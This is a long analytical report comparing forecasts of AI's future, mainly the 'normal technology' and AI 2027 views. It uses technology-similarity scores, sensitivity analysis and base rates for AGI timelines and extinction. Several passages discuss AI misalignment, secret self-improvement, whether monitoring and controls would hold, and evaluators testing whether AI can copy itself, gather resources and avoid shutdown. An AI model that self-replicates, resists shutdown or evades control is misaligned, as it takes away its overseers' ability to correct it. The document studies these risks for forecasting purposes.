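The AI Futures Project replied in 2025 that within two to ten years AI would enter a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds AI that is better at building AI. The loop would run inside AI companies, so slow adoption elsewhere would not hold it back. The resulting systems could then deal with obstacles outside those companies, for example by helping to design robots or persuading officials to cut red tape. On this view, the slow pace of change in hospitals and offices today is weak evidence of what will happen after the loop begins.

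The group also disputes the lesson drawn from self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the group thinks the two decades of development show how inefficiently current AI learns from data. A more efficient learner might discover a lot about society from the hundreds of millions of conversations people have with ChatGPT each day, without running any experiments. This argument is fair for driving, although teenagers start with years of experience of moving around. It is less convincing for drug trials, because even a perfect learner has to wait to see whether patients recover.

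The group also sees no reason for progress to stop near the human level. People who called the best forecasters of 1980 the limit of human ability would have been wrong, because researchers later found better forecasters and better ways to combine their judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in AI as Normal Technology that this misses their point. They count tools as part of human ability, so better AI also makes the people competing with it more capable.

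The two sides also disagree about how to treat a danger with no precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk because the true risk might be zero and research could reveal this. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters face the same kind of uncertainty about nuclear war. It recalls early March 2020, when people who relied on base rates thought the worst outcomes of the new coronavirus unlikely, while others extrapolated its growth and were right. The group admits that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, so the example shows that base rates can fail but not how often.

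Some people in the industry expect AI self-improvement. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60% chance of it by 2028.

### The joint statement

In July 2025, members of both groups attended a two-day workshop, where they looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published that November, lists eleven points on which both sides agreed.

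The two sides' most important points of agreement concern "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, it would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful.

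Both sides thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The three median dates from the *AI 2027* side were 2030, 2033 and 2035, each two to four years later than the same person's estimate in April. Both sides also thought AI could match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 and still fail to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. High test scores and silly mistakes are therefore poor evidence for either side.

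They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend, and that current AI should not control critical systems. Both would regard a secret burst of self-improvement as dangerous. They still differ on whether monitoring and other controls would be enough if alignment remained unsolved.

### The two rows of scores

Neither side has scored AI with the codebook. The scores below are a translation of their arguments.

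| Attribute | Normal-technology score | Transformative score | Gap | What the gap depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | 4 | 4 | 0 | Nothing, since both expect uses in almost every industry |
| Diffusion speed | 1 | 4 | 3 | Whether people and organisations set the pace |
| Capital intensity | 3 | 4 | 1 | How much a short lead over followers is worth |
| Dual use | 3 | 4 | 1 | Whether misuse still needs things that others control |
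| Autonomy | 1 | 4 | 3 | Whether people can keep control of capable systems |
| Destructive ceiling | 1 | 4 | 3 | Whether anything would stop a system that acted against people |

The rows are 11 points apart out of a possible 24, and diffusion, autonomy and destructive ceiling account for nine of those points.

The joint statement suggests that the two rows partly describe AI at different times. The *AI 2027* authors would accept something like the normal-technology row for AI before strong AGI, though they think AI might stop being normal slightly sooner and already consider its spread unusually fast. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept that strong AGI within a decade would not fit their row. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether, and how soon, AI will move from one row to the other.

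### One belief behind three scores

The three wide gaps all come from disagreement over whether AI's own capability can remove the obstacles to its use. If an AI could redesign a company's procedures, win over its regulators and build any robots it needed, it would spread quickly, people would struggle to supervise it, and defences built to stop human criminals might not stop it. An AI without those abilities would have to wait for people at every step, which would give them time to find its faults.

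This matters when a forecaster combines the scores. Suppose someone gives each of the three high scores a 20% chance of being right. If the scores were independent, the chance that all three were right would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three followed from the same belief, it would be 20%, 25 times as high. A forecaster can also err the other way, by counting three 4s as three separate warnings when they all follow from one belief.

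Narayanan and Kapoor write in AI as Normal Technology that their economic argument barely overlaps with their safety argument, so a person could accept one and reject the other. Someone who accepted only the economic argument might give AI 1 for diffusion and 4 for both autonomy and destructive ceiling. But they say the arguments separate only if the reader first grants a few premises, notably that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, which the AI Futures Project denies. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that people who mix the two views risk contradicting themselves, and think that if their own view is wrong, it is probably wrong "wholesale".

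A scorer can still use a mixed row, but should explain why the belief behind one high score doesn't raise the others.

### An objection to the translation

Narayanan and Kapoor could object to having a row at all. Their thesis is a causal account of how technology affects society, and they say they are not dividing technologies into normal and abnormal and placing AI in the first group. Anyone who shares that account agrees with them, whatever effects that person expects. They call their view both a prediction and a prescription.

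Part of the translation is valid despite this objection. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will spread over decades and that people will remain in control, and a forecaster can compare those predictions with the record of electricity. But the scores can change even if the technology doesn't. The 1 for autonomy, for example, reflects what deployers permit, so it is partly a recommendation, and it would rise if companies became careless.

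The row also covers only a limited period. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a world with AI far more advanced than today's and makes no prediction about what comes after. A forecaster who uses the row to estimate the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is probably applying it beyond the period its proponents meant it to cover.

*AI is not normal technology* makes a different objection, that gradual effects would not make AI the same kind of thing as past technologies. This is logically correct, and a good reason not to infer a low autonomy score from a low diffusion score. It is less damaging to Narayanan and Kapoor's position, because they argue separately that people can keep control.

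### Eight weeks of argument between 22 forecasters

The 22 people in the Forecasting Research Institute's study had a similar disagreement. In an earlier tournament, reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) gave specialists and superforecasters four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

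The follow-up was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and is described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the typical concerned participant 31.

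Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little influence on that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to the danger after the release of GPT-4.

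Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed. Short-term expectations also explained little of the disagreement. Participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

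Longer-term expectations explained more.

| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100? | 90% | 88% |
| When will AI replace humans as the main force shaping the future? | 2450 | 2045 |
| Will AI cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very poor within 1,000 years? | 30% | 40% |

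The groups agreed almost exactly about how capable AI would become this century. But the sceptics expected humans to remain the main force for centuries after AI overtook them in most mental work. Some said AI would also need strong physical abilities and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power, and it supports the idea that one belief explains the wide gaps in the scores.

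Rosenberg and colleagues also found disagreements about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. These disagreements stemmed from the different reference classes the groups had chosen before considering any evidence about AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group recalled that the arrival of humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents.

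The sample was small, and the organisers recruited people who disagreed strongly, so the medians don't represent specialists or forecasters in general. The study also predates most of the evidence behind today's scores. Even so, the participants did not expect AI's near-term economic effects, or progress in many of its capabilities, to change their estimates much. If they were right, a new survey of AI use could change the diffusion score without bringing the two sides closer on catastrophe.

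For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. People may reasonably take a colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but this influence also means that ten scorers from one camp are not ten independent judges.

### Observations that could prove each side wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more explicit about self-improvement. In 2025 Narayanan told O'Reilly that it would follow the usual patterns of diffusion. That September, he and Kapoor acknowledged in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved self-improvement. A year later, Narayanan (2026) wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as self-improvement. He still argued that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

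In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) to announce a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement. They think most existing tests use tasks with easily checked answers, where AI is advancing much faster than on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which could provide early evidence against their own view.

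They had also predicted in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, either at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. According to an account of an interview in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special set-up in 2025 or 2026.

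The AI Futures Project's reply doesn't list the evidence that would change the group's view, but its forecast of a self-improvement loop has a deadline, so it can be tested. The joint statement implies another test, because the two sides disagree about what happens once AI fully automates AI research. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect other bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, to slow it.

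| Observation | Whose view it would count against | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves itself without people leading the work | Normal technology | Not reached, though Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research in August |
| Companies develop and deploy strong AGI by about 2035 | Normal technology | Not reached |
| AI clearly beats trained teams at forecasting elections | Normal technology | Hard to settle, because the prediction doesn't say how large a lead would count |
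| AI is much better than trained people at talking others into harming their own interests | Normal technology | Hard to settle, because the tests discussed in the essay put no more than a £20 bonus at stake |
| A general personal assistant works without special set-up by the end of 2026 | Normal technology | Partly met at best, since none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee |
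| No self-improvement loop has begun by 2035 | Transformative | Too early to tell |
| AI does all AI research but progress barely accelerates | Transformative | Not yet testable, though METR thinks AI has already helped Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast |
| Evaluators find no ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 | Transformative, by making the concerned group less worried | The deadline is still more than three years away |

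Evidence from AI research has moved towards the transformative view since 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the field was nowhere close to self-improvement. It has not settled the question, because people still supervise that research. Adoption figures are even less useful for choosing between the views, since both sides expect AI to spread through the economy fairly gradually until strong AGI arrives.

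## Finding the nearest historical cases and testing how firmly they hold

The table below gives all the scores for the five comparison cases and for AI on both views.

| Technology | Generality | Diffusion speed | Capital intensity | Dual use | Autonomy | Destructive ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Internet | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Nuclear technology | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
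| Genetic engineering | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Encryption | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| AI (normal-technology scores) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| AI (transformative scores) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The distance between AI and each case is the sum of the differences in their scores, ignoring any minus signs. For AI on the normal-technology scores and genetic engineering, the calculation is:

|4 − 2| + |1 − 2| + |3 − 1| + |3 − 4| + |1 − 1| + |1 − 4| = 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 3 = 9

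The same calculation for every case gives these results, out of a possible 24:

| Comparison case | Distance from AI (normal-technology scores) | Distance from AI (transformative scores) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 | 13 |
| Internet | 4 | 11 |
| Genetic engineering | 9 | 10 |
| Nuclear technology | 10 | 13 |
| Encryption | 10 | 15 |

On the normal-technology scores, AI is very close to electricity. The two match exactly on the first four attributes and differ by one point each on autonomy and destructive ceiling. On the transformative scores, genetic engineering is the nearest case, but at a distance of 10 it is a poor match. Nuclear technology, the comparison that people worried about AI make most often, is no closer to transformative AI than electricity is. It matches on cost and destructive ceiling, but it has few uses, spread slowly and does nothing without people.

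Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, complain that people who call AI the new printing press or the new electricity rarely say which property they are comparing. The table lists the properties being compared, but it can't show whether two equal scores have the same cause. Qadri and colleagues point out that a library catalogue and an LLM both help people find information, but the catalogue directs them to a source while the LLM blends its sources into an answer. Two technologies could differ in that way and still have identical scores.

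### How close a case has to be

*The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, by the political scientists King and Zeng, offers a way to judge when historical cases are near enough to answer a what-if question, such as what would have happened if Canada had become an autocracy in 1996. King and Zeng measure the distance between two cases by dividing the difference on each variable by that variable's range, then averaging the results. If every range is the full four points of the scale, the distance is the sum of the differences divided by 24. The distance between electricity and normal-technology AI is then 8% of the maximum, and the distance between genetic engineering and transformative AI is 42%.

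Their rule of thumb is to count a case as near only if it is closer than the average distance between pairs of cases in the data. The five technologies form ten pairs, with distances that range from 4 (electricity and the internet) to 12 (nuclear technology and either the internet or encryption) and average 9. By this standard, normal-technology AI has two near cases, electricity and the internet, while genetic engineering narrowly fails to qualify. Transformative AI has no near cases.

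King and Zeng also prove that two statistical models can fit the same data equally well and still disagree about a case outside it, and that the most they can disagree by grows in proportion to the case's distance from the data. A model in which each extra year of education adds $1,000 to a person's income may be fine for one more year, but it also implies that 50 more years would add $50,000. Similarly, two forecasters could agree completely about the history of the five technologies and still make very different forecasts about transformative AI, and more study of that history would not show which of them was right.

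King and Zeng's other test is whether the new case lies within the data, and both versions of AI lie outside it. No comparison case scores above 1 for autonomy, so the transformative scores clearly fail. The normal-technology scores also fail, because the only cases that score 4 for generality score 0 for autonomy, and no mixture of the five scores 4 for generality and 1 for autonomy. But with only five cases, almost any set of six scores would fail this test, so distance is the more useful guide here.

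### Changing AI's scores

A scorer who accepts most of the normal-technology scores might still dispute one or two. The next table shows how changing those scores affects which historical case is nearest.

| Change to the normal-technology scores | Nearest case | Its distance | Next nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Electricity | 2 | Internet, 4 |
| Diffusion speed raised to 2 | Electricity and internet | 3 | Genetic engineering, 8 |
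| Diffusion speed raised to 3 | Internet | 2 | Electricity, 4 |
| Capital intensity lowered to 1 | Electricity and internet | 4 | Genetic engineering, 7 |
| Dual use raised to 4 | Electricity | 3 | Internet, 5 |
| Destructive ceiling raised to 4 | Electricity | 5 | Genetic engineering, 6 |
| Destructive ceiling and dual use both raised to 4 | Genetic engineering | 5 | Electricity, 6 |
| Destructive ceiling and capital intensity both raised to 4 | Electricity and nuclear technology | 6 | Genetic engineering, 7 |

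Diffusion speed matters most to the result. Raising AI's score on it by one point makes the internet as close a match as electricity. But someone who believes that AI could kill billions of people, and agrees with the other five scores, should still find AI closest to electricity.

The last two rows show why it isn't enough to change one score at a time. Raising either dual use or the destructive ceiling to 4 leaves electricity nearest, but raising both makes genetic engineering nearest. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers that tested how far a model's results depended on its inputs, and found that 42% had not properly explored the possible combinations. Changing one input at a time is safe only if the effects add up. The effects on each distance in the table do add up, but which distance is smallest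 can depend on several changes together.

The result for transformative AI is easier to overturn. If AI scores 3 instead of 4 on either dual use or destructive ceiling, the internet becomes the nearest case, at a distance of 10, and genetic engineering moves to 11. If autonomy is left out, the internet and genetic engineering tie at 7. Both would count as near, because the average distance between pairs of comparison cases is then 8.6. Autonomy is therefore the main reason that transformative AI has no close match.

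### Changing the other technologies' scores

Some of these results depend on applying a rule to AI but not to the older technologies. Lowering AI's capital intensity to 1 produced a tie, but only AI was scored on the cost of use. When electricity and the internet are also lowered to 1, the tie disappears, with electricity at a distance of 2 from AI and the internet at 3.

The diffusion scores have the opposite problem, because the normal-technology score for AI uses a stricter standard than the internet's score. If counting hours of use lowered the internet's score from 3 to 2, its distance from AI would fall from 4 to 3. If the score fell to 1, the distance would be 2, the same as electricity's. Electricity comes out closer to AI than the internet does partly because the internet is scored leniently.

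On the transformative scores, lowering genetic engineering to 3 for dual use puts it level with the internet at 11. Raising nuclear technology to 4 for dual use, as a scorer who ignored inspections might, also brings it to 11, only one point behind genetic engineering's original score. The scores therefore don't rule nuclear technology out, but they give no special reason to treat it as the right comparison.

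### The same test in 2019

Scores for AI in 2019 might be 2, 1, 1, 3, 0 and 1, in the order of the table. Most systems then did one kind of task, few firms used them, and a small company could build many of them. With those scores, electricity, the internet and encryption tie at a distance of 5, and genetic engineering is at 6. Only nuclear technology, at 9, is clearly further away. A forecaster in 2019 could have defended any of the three tied comparisons, and the choice would have depended more on the forecaster than on AI.

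Even on the more cautious normal-technology view, AI's 2026 scores are closer to electricity's (two points away) than to AI's own 2019 scores (five points away). Part of the change since 2019 comes from scoring LLMs instead of machine learning in general.

### Counting some attributes more than others

A scorer who thinks that some attributes matter more than others can multiply each difference by a weight before adding:

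distance = w₁|a₁ − t₁| + w₂|a₂ − t₂| + … + w₆|a₆ − t₆|

Here a₁ to a₆ are AI's scores, t₁ to t₆ are the other technology's scores, and w₁ to w₆ are the weights.

On the normal-technology scores, electricity remains the nearest case under most choices of weights. If the other attributes count equally, the internet overtakes it only when the destructive ceiling counts more than three times as much as each of them. Transformative AI's nearest case changes more easily. Doubling the weight of generality makes the internet nearest. Doubling the weight of capital intensity creates a three-way tie between the internet, genetic engineering and nuclear technology, and any weight above double makes nuclear technology nearest. Someone who thinks the most important thing about AI is how few organisations can afford to build it would weight capital intensity this heavily.

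Ignoring an attribute gives it a weight of zero, and people who compare technologies in words do this all the time. Makrehchi compares AI with nuclear technology on risk, with the Industrial Revolution on economic change and with earlier computing on continuity. Separating risk from economics is sensible, but a rough check against the table suggests that nuclear technology isn't the closest match even on risk. On dual use, autonomy and destructive ceiling alone, transformative AI is three points from genetic engineering and six from nuclear technology. On the three economic attributes, it is three points from the internet and four from electricity.

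When nobody knows the right weights, a computer can try thousands of random sets, recalculating the totals and ranking the options each time. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) ranks countries this way, using stochastic multiobjective acceptability analysis (SMAA). The share of runs in which an option takes a given rank is its "rank acceptability index" for that rank. If every set of weights is equally likely, electricity is nearest to normal-technology AI in about 83% of cases, and the internet is nearest in nearly all the others. Genetic engineering is closer than the internet to transformative AI in only 59% of cases.

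### Trying every combination of scores

The same method works for uncertain scores. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) describes versions that vary the scores as well as the weights. With equal weights and whole-number scores, the combinations are few enough to list in a spreadsheet, so random sampling is unnecessary.

The results below keep AI's generality at 4 and treat every combination of the other five scores as equally likely. A tie counts as half for each tied case. The first row allows each score to be up to one point above or below the normal-technology view, which gives 243 combinations. The second allows 3 or 4 on each attribute, which gives 32. The third allows any score between the normal-technology and transformative views, inclusive, which gives 256.

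| Scores allowed for AI | Electricity nearest | Internet nearest | Genetic engineering nearest | Nuclear technology nearest | Encryption nearest | Median distance to nearest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one point of normal technology | 75% | 24% | 0% | Under 1% | 0% | 4 |
| 3 or 4 on each attribute | 0% | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 8 |
| Anything between the two views | 29% | 52% | 19% | Under 1% | 0% | 6 |

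When the scores can vary between the two original sets, the internet is the nearest case more often than any other technology, although it is not the nearest on either original set. Genetic engineering is nearest in the second row only when dual use and destructive ceiling both score 4, so a forecaster who reported it as the match for transformative AI would be relying on the most extreme scores the scale allows. In 41% of the second row's combinations, no technology is a close match, because even the nearest is at a distance of 9 or more.

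A weakness of the third row is that it treats the scores as independent, although those for diffusion, autonomy and destructive ceiling probably rise together. It therefore includes many combinations that hardly anyone would defend. If those three scores have to move together from 1 to 4, the internet is still nearest half the time, electricity's share rises to 38%, and genetic engineering's falls to 13%. The internet therefore leads even without the odd combinations, but its lead depends on giving the middle of the range as much credence as the ends. The first two rows are better suited to a forecaster who thinks that one camp or the other is right.

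Saltelli and colleagues distinguish uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain a result is, from sensitivity analysis, which finds the inputs responsible. *Sensitivity analysis*, a guide to testing indices, offers the rule of thumb that a few inputs usually cause most of the uncertainty. The rule holds here. If a scorer established that AI's diffusion score was 1, electricity's share in the third row would rise from 29% to 84%. If the score was 3 or 4, the internet's share would be 88%. Learning AI's autonomy score would change none of the shares, though it would change the distances by up to three points. Research on diffusion is therefore the best way to settle which case is nearest, while research on autonomy is more useful for judging whether any case is near enough.

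### What to report

Published indices already report this kind of uncertainty. The *Global Innovation Index 2025*, from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, gives each economy's rank with a confidence interval. Auditors at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre calculated the intervals by varying the weights, the estimates for missing data and the formula for combining the 78 indicators. The intervals let readers see whether a difference in rank would remain under another reasonable method.

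A forecaster comparing technologies should likewise report both how often each case is nearest and how near it is. For the normal-technology view, electricity is nearest in 75% of combinations, at a median distance of 4 across all combinations. For the transformative view, the internet is nearest in 75%, but at a median distance of 8, and often no case passes King and Zeng's test. Reporting only the frequency would make the two results look equally solid.

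The forecaster should also keep the next-nearest cases. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, studied private-equity investments and found that a whole reference class gave better results than a few analogies the decision maker already knew. In a second study, film revenue forecasts that used similarity between cases beat regression models. A structured procedure for collecting experts' analogies can also help. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, experts listed past cases, rated how similar each was and matched its outcome to the possible outcomes of a current conflict. Their forecasts were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts who didn't use the procedure.

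Unlike forecasters of AI, the researchers in these studies could check the forecasts against what happened. For example, Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, forecast a company's sales using the later growth of past companies that resembled it on one characteristic, such as size or profit margin. With records of 21,808 American firms, they could test which characteristic worked best, and past profit margins did especially well. They could also test how many companies to include, since a small class may be unrepresentative and a large one may contain companies that are not much alike.

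Five technologies are too few for that test. The distances show which cases resemble AI on the six attributes, but the claim that those attributes predict how a technology turns out still depends on the reasons given for choosing them.

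## From nearest cases to base rates for timelines and catastrophe

A forecaster can turn a nearest case into a forecast by looking up what happened to it. On the normal-technology scores, the nearest case is electricity, whose productivity gains came nearly 40 years after Edison's first central station opened. The same delay after ChatGPT's release would put AI's gains in about 2062. This comparison can't show how likely that date is, because a base rate needs more than one case.

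Forecasters need different historical records for timelines and catastrophe. To forecast timelines, they need to know how many years technologies took to arrive or spread, and history has many examples. Forecasting human extinction requires knowing how often a technology has killed everyone, which has never happened.

### Each year of research as a trial

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, forecast when researchers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much AI research people have done and that nobody has built AGI.

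The simplest rule for forecasting from a track record alone comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He reasoned that if the sun has risen on all N observed days, the chance that it will rise tomorrow is (N + 1) / (N + 2). By 2020, AI research had gone 64 years without producing AGI, so the rule puts the chance of another year's failure at 65/66 and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at about 20%.

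This is too high, because the same rule gives the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The estimate also depends on the trivial choice of how long a trial lasts. If each trial lasts two years instead of one, the 91% becomes 83%, and if each lasts a month, it becomes 99%.

Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a lower first-year chance, 1/N, to suit the difficulty of the project. In Davidson's preferred version, the chance of success in the next year, after n years of failure, is:

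1 / (N + n)

The chance of success within the next m years is then m / (N + n + m − 1). If the first-year chance was 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the annual chance only to 1/364. A very low forecast for AGI by 2036 therefore requires a reason to think that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

We can use a past technology's development time to set N, because the rule gives a 50% chance of success within the first N − 1 years. Electricity took 51 years to go from Faraday's discovery to Edison's station. Setting N − 1 to 51 makes N 52 and gives about a 12% chance, as seen from 2020, of AGI by 2036. But electricity succeeded, and a fair estimate should also allow for projects that failed. Davidson used four reference classes instead.

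| Reference class | Evidence | First-year chance | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years | 1/300 (cautious) or 1/50 (optimistic) | Most informative |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | Two in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Ten projects, with less than half a success expected in a decade | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
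| Notable mathematical conjectures | How long past conjectures stayed open | About 1/170 | Least informative |

Davidson settled on 1/300, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 if every calendar year counts equally. But AI research has grown quickly, so far more of it happens each year now than in the 1960s. Counting growth in researchers' total years of work raises the figure to 8%, and counting growth in the computing power used for the largest systems raises it to 15%. Davidson combined these versions, gave a 10% weight to AGI being impossible, and reached central estimates of 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. Davidson chose the weights by intuition and expected others to get different answers.

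### The same forecast in late 2026

The method counts six more years without AGI as six more failures, which cuts the calendar-year estimate for 2036 from 4% to 2.6%. The lower estimate is hard to take seriously because the method ignores how close researchers are to succeeding. Davidson acknowledged this weakness in 2021 and thought it made the near-term forecasts too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI, but it probably makes them too low now.

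Expert forecasts are much higher. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts a panel made in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, four times Davidson's figure. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, so the overall chance by 2039 is roughly 20% (80% × 25%). The panel's definition is somewhat easier to meet than Davidson's, since the AI may cost up to five times as much as a person and has to beat the 90th-percentile professional on only 90% of the tasks in each non-physical occupation.

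Other methods give earlier and later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power point to the 2030s. In the most recent large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines. Much of the dispute about timelines is therefore about how quickly AI will diffuse.

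The AI Futures Project expects an important step much sooner. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when AI will be so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most and AI experts less, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The panel's dates may therefore be too late, though accuracy over 18 months is weak evidence of accuracy in forecasts for 2050.

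### Sudden jumps in past technologies

Davidson's rule spreads the chance of success fairly evenly over time, but some technologies have jumped ahead of their trend. The research group AI Impacts looked for these jumps in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it last updated substantially in 2020. It measured each jump by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and usually grows by 2 a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years.

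| What AI Impacts counted | Number | Trends affected, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps of at least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| Jumps of at least 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| Jumps of at least 100 years that clearly broke the past trend | 14 | 12 |

Ten events caused the 14 jumps in the last row. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists them, including an Egyptian pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first intercontinental missile and the first nuclear weapons. Before then, explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

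Almost a third of the trends had a large, clear jump, but AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to have one, so the share for technology in general is probably lower. Even in this sample, the average chance of such a jump was about 1% per trend per decade. The two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no jump of even ten years' worth of progress. Jumps were more common in single features, such as the size of a ship, than in overall performance.

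This record is evidence against expecting a sudden leap in AI's general ability, though none of these technologies could help to design its successor. If a leap does happen, it may start a period of faster progress, as Grace suspects jumps often do. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump.

### Base rates for extinction and control

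Freitas-Groff provides the most extensive set of base rates for catastrophe. Depending on the reference class and the method of averaging, Freitas-Groff estimates the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The estimated share of humans' current resources that AI would control is between 5% and 60%. The table gives the average for each of the main classes.

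| What AI is classed with | Chance of extinction within 50 years | AI's share of control after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent species | 6.7% | 6% |
| Past inventions | 3.9% | 14% |
| Alleged extinction threats | 0.005% | No estimate |
| Governments and companies | No estimate | 20% |
| Existing AI systems | 0.07% | 31% |

The figures for control are less alarming than they look. In a discussion of the results, Freitas-Groff explained that they estimate how much of the future's value will depend on what AI systems do, and people might still be directing those systems. The 14% for inventions instead measures the chance that a major invention transforms the world.

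A single reference class can also give very different base rates. By one estimate, half of all species of large animals died out soon after humans arrived. Humans are one of eight great ape species, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average for a great ape species is about 6%. The average across 450 primate species is about 0.1%. The choice between these figures depends on which animals seem intelligent enough to stand in for AI.

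### Estimating a risk from zero events

No invention has caused human extinction, but that doesn't make the risk zero. For past inventions, Freitas-Groff used a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which is equivalent to having seen half an extinction and half a survival before looking at any history. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is:

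0.5 / (n + 1)

The estimated risk is 6.25% with seven threatening inventions and 0.6% with 81. These counts correspond roughly to Freitas-Groff's highest and lowest risk estimates. For the low estimate, Freitas-Groff counted every invention on a historical list that could feature in a plausible story about extinction. For the high one, Freitas-Groff used the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly call extinction risks to estimate how many past inventions would have seemed as dangerous. Humanity survived all the inventions in either count, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from the rule for deciding which ones were threatening.

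The estimate depends on the prior as much as on the count, so the next table compares Freitas-Groff's prior with Laplace's rule and with a version of Davidson's rule that starts from a 1 in 300 chance per invention.

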